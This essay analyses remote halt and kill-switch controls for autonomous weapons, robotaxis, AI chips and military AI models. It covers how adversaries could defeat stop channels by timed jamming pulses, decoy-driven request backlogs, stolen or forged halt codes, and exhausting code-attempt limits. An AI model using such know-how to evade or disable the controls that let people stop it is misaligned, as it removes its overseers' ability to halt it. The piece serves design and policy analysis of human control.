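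Suppose an armed robot guards a depot in a town behind the front, and a missed halt would do 100 times as much harm as a false one. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 1 per cent, so the robot should stop when the channel goes silent even if its owner would want that only 2 per cent of the time. For a naval gun with missiles approaching, a false halt might do 100 times as much harm as a missed one. The threshold is then 100/101, or about 99 per cent, and the gun should keep firing unless its owner almost certainly wants it to stop.

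The aircraft falls between these two. A reconnaissance drone with a safe place to land is more like the robot, while a drone protecting infantry in the open is more like the naval gun.

The nuclear deterrent is harder to classify because wrongly stopping an attack and wrongly letting it continue would both do enormous harm. Only the ratio of the two harms affects the threshold, so if they are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. For bombers launched on an unconfirmed alarm, *a* could easily be higher than 50 per cent, since the alarm may well be false. After a deliberate decision to attack, *a* would be close to zero. Much of the disagreement over postlaunch destruct is about the ratio. General Power worried mainly about an enemy disabling the force, and Frankel about a launch that nobody could undo.

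### When the enemy learns the rule

The enemy can change *a*, which the cost rule treats as fixed. If silence stops the weapon, the enemy has more reason to jam in battle, so silence becomes weaker evidence that the owner wants a stop.

Suppose the owner wants to call off 5 missions in every 100, and a missed halt is 100 times as bad as a false one. At first, 10 per cent of missions lose contact by accident, whether or not the owner wants to call them off. Of the 10 weapons that fall silent, an average of 0.5 have owners who want them to stop, so *a* is 5 per cent. That is well above the threshold of 1 per cent, so stopping looks like the right choice.

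Now the enemy learns the rule and jams only the missions the owner wants to continue. The table shows what happens as jamming increases.

| Wanted missions that lose contact | *a* | Cost per 100 missions if silence means stop | Cost if silence means carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9.5 | 50 |
| 53% | 1% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.6% | 85.5 | 50 |

At 90 per cent, the designer would do better to let the weapons carry on. But the enemy then has less reason to jam, so contact improves, *a* rises back towards 5 per cent, and stopping looks better again. A designer who measures *a* under one rule and then switches to the other will keep getting the wrong answer.

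An owner can choose between the rules by assessing each at the level of jamming it would provoke. In this example, stopping gives a loss of 85.5 under heavy jamming, and carrying on gives a loss of 50 under light jamming, so carrying on is better. If the loss from a missed halt were 1,000 instead of 100, carrying on would give a loss of 500, and stopping would be better even under the heaviest jamming the enemy could manage. Accounting for the enemy's response therefore matters most when the losses from the two errors are not too far apart. An owner could also try to keep the rule secret, but an enemy could learn it by jamming a few weapons and watching what they do.

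### Stopping by degrees

A partial stop can come in steps, each with its own cost if the stop turns out to be false.

| Step | What the weapon can still do | Cost of a false halt |
|---|---|---|
| No new targets | Finish attacks on targets a person has approved | Targets that nobody has approved yet escape |
| Hold fire | Move, watch, track and relay data | Every target survives for as long as the pause lasts |
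| Withdraw | Travel to a set area and wait | The position is left uncovered, and returning takes time and fuel |
| Disarm | Wait for its owner to collect it | The weapon is out of the battle, perhaps permanently |

Like the 2012 directive, the US Department of Defense guide recommends the first step when communications fail unexpectedly. It adds that approvals already given should expire after a suitable time.

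The cost rule applies to each step separately. Suppose that holding fire prevents 95 of the 100 units of harm from a missed halt and causes 1 unit if the halt is false. Its threshold is 1/(1 + 95), or about 1 per cent. Withdrawing prevents another 4 units but causes another 5 if the halt is false, because the weapon gives up its position. The threshold for that extra step is 5/(5 + 4), or about 56 per cent. A silence may therefore justify holding fire but not withdrawing. The weapon should usually stay where it is unless it is running out of fuel, the enemy may capture it, or a truce requires it to leave.

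Disarming deserves the most caution, especially if it destroys the weapon. Once the weapon has stopped firing, disarming mainly protects the people who will recover it and keeps an enemy from using it.

The steps can also be timed. A drone might stop accepting new targets after ten seconds without a signal, hold its fire after a minute and return to base after twenty minutes. The enemy would then have to keep jamming, and risk revealing its position, to cause the more disruptive false halts.

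This timetable would be useless for the naval gun. Every approaching missile is a new target, so even the mildest step in the table would leave the ship undefended. A better partial stop might be for the gun to ignore slow or distant aircraft and keep shooting at fast objects heading straight for the ship.

### Getting permission back

A stopped weapon also needs a rule for starting again. Under Oktenli's proposal, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, restrictions take effect immediately, but permissions return only after sustained evidence or new approval.

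Oktenli wants to prevent "permission flapping", in which a weapon near a threshold keeps gaining and losing permission to fire. A thermostat avoids a similar problem by using two thresholds. It might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so a small change near 20 does nothing. In Oktenli's example, one clean sensor frame should not cancel thirty seconds of corrupted ones. He would also tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track or the position estimate changes before the weapon fires, the permission should no longer apply.

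Short pulses of jamming can exploit slow recovery as well as quick recovery. Suppose a weapon loses permission after one second of jamming and needs 60 seconds of clean signal to regain it. A one-second pulse every minute keeps it stopped indefinitely. If the weapon recovered instantly, the enemy would have to jam continuously to keep it stopped. Slow recovery therefore cuts the jamming time needed by a factor of about sixty and makes the jammer harder to find.

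A short delay before restricting the weapon would help. If the weapon loses permission only after five seconds of jamming, the enemy must jam for five seconds each time, or about 8 per cent of the time. However, the weapon may act on bad information during those five seconds.

Fresh approval from an operator is a stronger remedy. An authenticated order that lasts a tenth of a second and is sent at a random moment has about a 98 per cent chance of missing a one-second jamming pulse. If the operator's transmitter repeated the order every few seconds, the weapon could work for most of each minute. The enemy would then have to go back to jamming almost continuously, or steal the key. Fresh approval helps less if the weapon lost permission because its sensors were unreliable, since the operator may be unable to see the target either.

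Slow recovery is least suitable for air defense. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in a minute, so a battery that waited a minute to recover could miss the entire attack. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defense facing a mass attack needs a different recovery rule, and he wants each program to work out its own instead of adopting one number. He also wants testers to record what a weapon is permitted to do throughout a simulated attack, which would show whether pulses can switch it on and off or keep it off.

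### When every unit stops at once

A commander wants a single order that can stop the whole force on the day of a ceasefire, but that is also the order an enemy would most like to send on any other day. Suppose twenty sentry guns protect a base, and each covers part of its neighbours' ground. If one stops, its neighbours can fill the gap, but if all twenty stop, the base is undefended. An attacker therefore gains much more than twenty times as much from stopping all the guns together as from stopping one.

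Giving each gun its own halt code makes it harder for an enemy to stop them all. If each theft of a code has a 10 per cent chance of discovery, independent of the others, an enemy has a 90 per cent chance of stealing a single shared code unnoticed, but only about a 12 per cent chance (0.9<sup>20</sup>) of stealing twenty separate codes unnoticed. The commander loses little, because her transmitter can send twenty orders almost as easily as one. But the codes must also be kept in different places. An enemy that takes apart a captured gun gets only that gun's code, while one that captures the command post may get all twenty.

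Under the US Department of Defense guide, an operator should be able to stop a whole group at once, and to stop a single unit if it ignores a valid order to the group.

Separate halt codes do not help if the guns stop whenever they lose their signal, because one jammer can then stop them all without any code. The owner could set some guns to wait longer than others without a signal before stopping, so that a short burst of jamming stops only a few. In a ceasefire, however, the guns with the longest waits would be the last to stop.

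### Stalled taxis in San Francisco

A cautious choice can cause delays when many machines make it at once, as hundreds of driverless taxis did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was new. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

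In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and more than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself. Requests for help surged at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

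A summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, mistakenly gives the number of stops, over 1,500, as the number of stalled robotaxis. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, which agrees with the remaining 4 per cent in Waymo's figures.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six in the agency's records for the previous Saturday. One stationary taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo says the surge in requests began at about 5 p.m., but one of its cars had already blocked traffic near the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., and firefighters had to move it.

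The cars do not seem to have malfunctioned. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure". Waiting for help at a dark junction is sensible for one car, but these cars all relied on the same remote staff. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, so even if all of them had been helping in the outage area, each would have had about twelve cars.

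An enemy could create the same kind of backlog in a force of drones that ask a supervisor whenever they are unsure. Enough decoys could keep the supervisors busy and most of the drones waiting, without jamming or stolen codes.

When Waymo suspended its service, it directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, which kept the fleet from adding to the congestion. Parking is a much better safe state than waiting at a junction. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional blackout, so cars no longer need to send a request about each dark light. This should shorten the queue, but it depends on the message arriving, and a false message could make hundreds of cars drive less cautiously at the same time.

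A later failure in Wuhan, China, may be a closer parallel to a jammed weapon. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped, according to a traffic police officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes this to a lost connection with Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule to stop in place. Cars behind ran into some of the taxis, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Baidu had still not published the cause when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that a limited service had resumed. The lost connection is therefore unconfirmed as the cause.

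A draft Chinese safety standard, finished in June, takes a different approach from Waymo's broadcast. 凤凰网科技 reports that the standard would require a car with a poor connection to handle the situation with its own systems rather than leave it to remote staff. A car that can find a place to park could then get out of the road without a message from its owner.

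## Whether the switch creates a weakness of its own

A driverless car that parks by itself gives an attacker no message to forge. Some critics of stop controls think a machine should have no remote stop at all. They argue that anyone who steals the codes, bribes an insider or finds a software flaw could use the same control as the owner, and that this danger lasts as long as the machine does, even if the owner never needs the control. General Power made an early version of this argument when he objected to destruct devices on missiles.

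### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

In the summer of 2025, NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, came under pressure from some American policymakers, who wanted chips to contain a remote off switch to limit misuse, and from China, which suspected that NVIDIA's chips already had security holes. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the company's chief security officer, David Reber, published a denial in early August, after the Chinese regulator had summoned NVIDIA.

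NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security has several layers so that one flaw cannot shut down a whole system, but a kill switch creates a single point of failure. A switch wired into the chip is also permanent, so users cannot remove it if someone finds a way to abuse it. NVIDIA compares building in such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the customer shouldn't be driving.

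NVIDIA had a commercial reason to argue this, since few foreign customers want chips that the US government can turn off. The company accepts features such as the remote wipe on a phone, because the user controls them, and it promises customers timely software updates. But anyone who can send a machine an update it will accept can probably also send one that stops it. A chip without a kill switch may still give an attacker a way to disable it, and its maker has to guard the update keys as carefully as it would guard the keys to a kill switch.

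### Keys under doormats

Cryptographers had made a more detailed case ten years earlier, though about reading messages rather than stopping machines. Police forces wanted "exceptional access", a way to read encrypted messages and phones when they had legal authority. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), written by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, argued that no one could provide this without creating serious new risks.

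One argument against exceptional access is that it would put old messages at risk. Modern messaging services delete each key right after use, so a thief who breaks in learns little about past messages, but exceptional access would require somebody to keep keys that open everything. Another argument is that it would make software more complicated, and each new feature can interact with others to create a flaw.

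The stored keys would attract thieves and tempt insiders. Engineers normally protect very valuable keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several holders. Abelson and colleagues argue that the police's demand for rapid access would make both precautions impractical.

The best evidence offered by those who argue that a halt channel creates a weakness of its own comes from telephone networks. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. They listened through an interface that the manufacturer had built into a Vodafone telephone switch for lawful wiretaps. When the US National Security Agency examined telephone switches with similar government-mandated interfaces, it found security problems in every one submitted for testing.

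### An army that holds its own keys

A halt channel can create weaknesses of its own. The stop key is a valuable target, an insider can sell it, and the software that checks it can contain mistakes. Speed also matters, since a commander may have only minutes to stop a drone after a truce begins.

Comparing a halt switch to a police-held key for phones fails because of who bears the risk. A phone's user is exposed if the key is stolen but gains nothing directly from the police having it. A state that can halt its own weapons also suffers if an enemy steals the key, but it benefits whenever it needs to call off an attack. NVIDIA has compared a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, but an army with a halt switch is the car's owner and holds the remote itself.

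An army also needs far fewer keyholders than a system that serves thousands of police agencies in many countries. It can test its stop order openly in exercises, whereas police use wiretaps in secret, which makes testing harder. A false halt is usually obvious, so the owner can change the key afterwards, whereas a thief can read stolen messages for years without anyone noticing. But changing the key afterwards would help little if the first false halt came at the start of an invasion.

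In weapons, digital signatures can remedy one weakness that Abelson and colleagues describe. Anyone who obtains a shared secret key can forge messages as well as read them. If all twenty drones over the valley had the same key, an enemy could take it from a crashed drone and use it to stop the other nineteen. With digital signatures, the commander signs each order with a private key, and the drones carry only a public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. To forge an order, the enemy then has to get the private key from the people who hold it.

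### How many people should it take to stop a force?

An owner can divide the authority to halt by giving several officers their own private keys and having each weapon count the valid signatures on an order. Frankel's split destruct codes use the same principle, but with signatures nobody has to assemble a complete code in one place.

Suppose five officers hold keys. Each has a 2 per cent chance of being a traitor who would halt the force for the enemy, and a 20 per cent chance of being out of reach when the owner needs a halt. If these chances are independent, the two risks are as follows.

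| Who can halt the force | Probability that traitors can halt it | Probability that the owner can reach too few holders |
|---|---|---|
| One particular officer | 2% | 20% |
| Any one of the five | 9.6% | 0.03% |
| Any two of the five | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Any three of the five | 0.008% | 5.8% |
| All five together | 3 in a billion | 67% |

If any one of the five officers can order a halt, the owner can almost always get one, but the enemy needs to recruit only one of the five. Requiring all five to sign virtually rules out a false halt by traitors, but the owner would fail to stop the force two times in three. A single traitor could also block every halt by refusing to sign.

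Letting any two signers trigger a halt works well against both false halts and missed ones. If the owner expects to need one halt during the period, requiring a third signature is worthwhile only when a false halt is more than about 14 times as bad as a missed one.

As with radios, these figures are wrong if several officers can fail for the same reason. A spy who has recruited one officer may know which of that officer's friends to approach next. If all five work in the same headquarters and there is a 3 per cent chance that an attack cuts off the building, at least 3 per cent of halts will fail under every rule.

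Collecting signatures also takes time, the difficulty that Abelson and colleagues raised about splitting keys. Suppose that five officers are all reachable and take 10 minutes each to answer on average, with times that follow an exponential distribution, the usual model for random waiting times. The first answer then comes after 2 minutes on average, the second after 4.5, the third after about 8 and the fifth after about 23. For a one-hour drone flight, the difference between requiring two signatures and requiring five could be decisive.

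An owner can reduce this delay by making a short halt easier to order than a long one. For example, any officer might be able to pause the force once for ten minutes, while extending the pause would take three signatures. A lone traitor could then cause a false halt of only ten minutes. An honest officer could stop the shooting at once and use the pause to find two colleagues to sign the extension. The scheme suits a force that can safely pause for ten minutes, but that could be far too long for a ship under missile attack.

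### Votes and vetoes in the missile fields

The Minuteman force has long used a divided system, although it works only before launch. According to Adkins's *ICBM Command and Control*, each squadron has five underground launch centres and 50 silos, and any centre can command any silo in its squadron. Two officers staff each centre. Wiese's Air Force article, *The myth of the big red button*, explains that a launch normally takes votes from two crews, so at least four officers have to act. This is a 2-of-5 rule within the squadron, though the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* notes that the second vote can also come from an airborne command post.

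A crew can also send an inhibit command to prevent a launch, and the controls made this much easier than voting for one. *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (Cannon, 2018) covers the equipment of about 1968. The launch switch needed a special key, which the crew kept in a container that opened only with both officers' combinations. The inhibit switch was on the same panel, under a plastic cover that crews normally left open. Cannon, a retired Air Force chief master sergeant, calls instant access to it "a safety requirement".

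If one crew's veto were final, a single disloyal crew could block a launch the president had ordered. The Air Force therefore allows several centres together to override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. Wiese does not say how many centres this takes. The arrangement lets a loyal crew act against a rogue one without giving any crew control of the whole squadron. However, enough disloyal or deceived crews could override a justified veto.

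The Air Force can bypass the missile crews. The War Zone reports that crews have to send the missiles a "stand-down" message every six hours, and that if a crew does not respond within ten minutes, the missiles begin listening for a launch command from an aircraft. A crew's silence does not launch the missiles, but it takes the crew out of the decision, so killing or locking up the crews would not be enough to halt the force.

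Dividing authority among five centres gives less protection if they all depend on the same equipment. Adkins explains that the first Minuteman network used neither encryption nor authentication. It relied on a tough casing and on air pressure inside the buried cables, which would drop and set off an alarm if someone cut in. Until the Air Force added cryptographic protection in the 1970s, an intruder who tapped a cable without losing pressure might have been able to forge an inhibit command, however carefully the Air Force had chosen its crews.

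Early Minuteman silos also used a continuous tone from the launch centre as a safeguard. A safety switch stayed on "safe" while a silo received the tone and moved to "armed" when the tone stopped. The crew began a launch by stopping the tone. Cannon does not discuss broken cables, but a break that cut off the tone would presumably also have moved the switch to "armed". The missile would still have needed launch votes, but a fault or a saboteur cutting the cable could have removed one of the barriers to launch.

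Crews who have lost contact with a missile cannot send it an inhibit command, no matter how many of them agree. Although an officer quoted by Wiese says there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system", a fault in October 2010 interrupted communication between launch control and 50 missiles at a base in Wyoming for nearly 45 minutes (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*). An Air Force spokesman said that the public was never in danger.

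### A lock that shuts out its owner

Permissive action links are coded locks that keep people without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting them in the 1960s, partly because it had stationed weapons with allied forces and had little besides armed guards to prevent their use. These locks show how a defense against false codes can itself disable a weapon, although they are not halt channels.

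A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, later versions of one four-digit type allowed a limited number of tries and then locked until someone reset them. The next type had six digits and also locked after too many tries. If it allowed five, a thief would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing the code.

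The limit on wrong codes also lets a saboteur who does not know the code disable the weapon until a technician resets it, simply by entering wrong numbers. On some later locks, too many wrong codes disable the weapon permanently, and it has to return to the factory. That is a sensible choice if the owner is more worried about theft than about losing the use of the weapon. A saboteur who can reach the keypad can probably damage the weapon in other ways too.

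A limit on code attempts is more dangerous when the enemy can use them up by radio, as it could with Frankel's destruct receiver. A burst of wrong codes would cause that receiver to miss a real halt command. On a drone that needed a code to keep fighting, the same burst would cause a false halt.

### Who may switch off a military AI model

In NSPM-11, its June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, the White House told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models.

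Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example when operations depend on a supplier, but must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* says the policy strips vendors of the ability to disable deployed systems. The memorandum's wording is less absolute. Its condition about government approval seems to cover disabling a system as well as changing it, in which case a vendor could keep a switch that the government had approved.

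A contract cannot deliver everything the wording requires. It can penalize a company for switching off a model, but a company that runs the model on its own computers can still switch it off. To remove that ability, the government would have to run the model on machines it controls and check every update before installing it. Contracts don't bind adversaries, so the government can keep them out only with technical and physical protection.

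The memorandum still requires AI systems to be controllable, but it moves the switch from the supplier to the government, in line with NVIDIA's distinction between a dealer's remote control and an owner's. The drawback is that a supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous flaw or tampering in a model, and would then have to persuade an official before it could act.

### The risk of having no switch

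If a force can't be stopped once it is launched, its owner has to trust everyone able to launch it. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, argues that for years this meant trusting the crews. The eight-digit code they needed to unlock the missiles was 00000000, and they all knew it. Two crews acting together could therefore have launched without receiving anything from their superiors, and nobody could have stopped the missiles in flight.

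The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros was never used to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair has good evidence against this. A 1973 technical manual gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and the launch checklist of the time had no step for entering a different code. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 describes a plan to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the code from them. From then on, crews had to receive the code with the launch order. The command made the change partly to save money, because it could manage with fewer crews if one officer was allowed to sleep on duty.

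Stricter control over launching makes a halt channel less necessary, but it doesn't help when the people with the codes order an attack by mistake. It is also harder to achieve for drones, because many more people can launch them. If an enemy captured a control station and used it to send a swarm against its owner's troops, officers elsewhere who held the halt keys could still stop the swarm.

A rough comparison shows when a switch is worth having. Over a force's years in service, let *s* be the chance of an unwanted attack, *r* the chance that the switch would stop it, and *H* the harm it would do. Let *v* be the chance that an enemy captures the switch and uses it in a war, and *D* the harm from losing the force at that moment. The switch reduces the expected harm if:

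*srH* > *vD*

Suppose *s* is 1 in 1,000, *r* is 90 per cent and *v* is 1 in 100. The switch is then worthwhile only if an unwanted attack is more than 11 times as bad as losing the force. If *s* is 1 in 100, as it might be for drones that many people can launch, the attack has to be only slightly worse than losing the force.

The owner can change these chances. Dividing the halt keys lowers *v*, and so would Frankel's disable code. Better locks and checks before launch lower *s*. The Air Force has spent decades on those locks and checks for Minuteman, but it does not appear to have published an estimate of *v* for a missile that its owner could destroy in flight.
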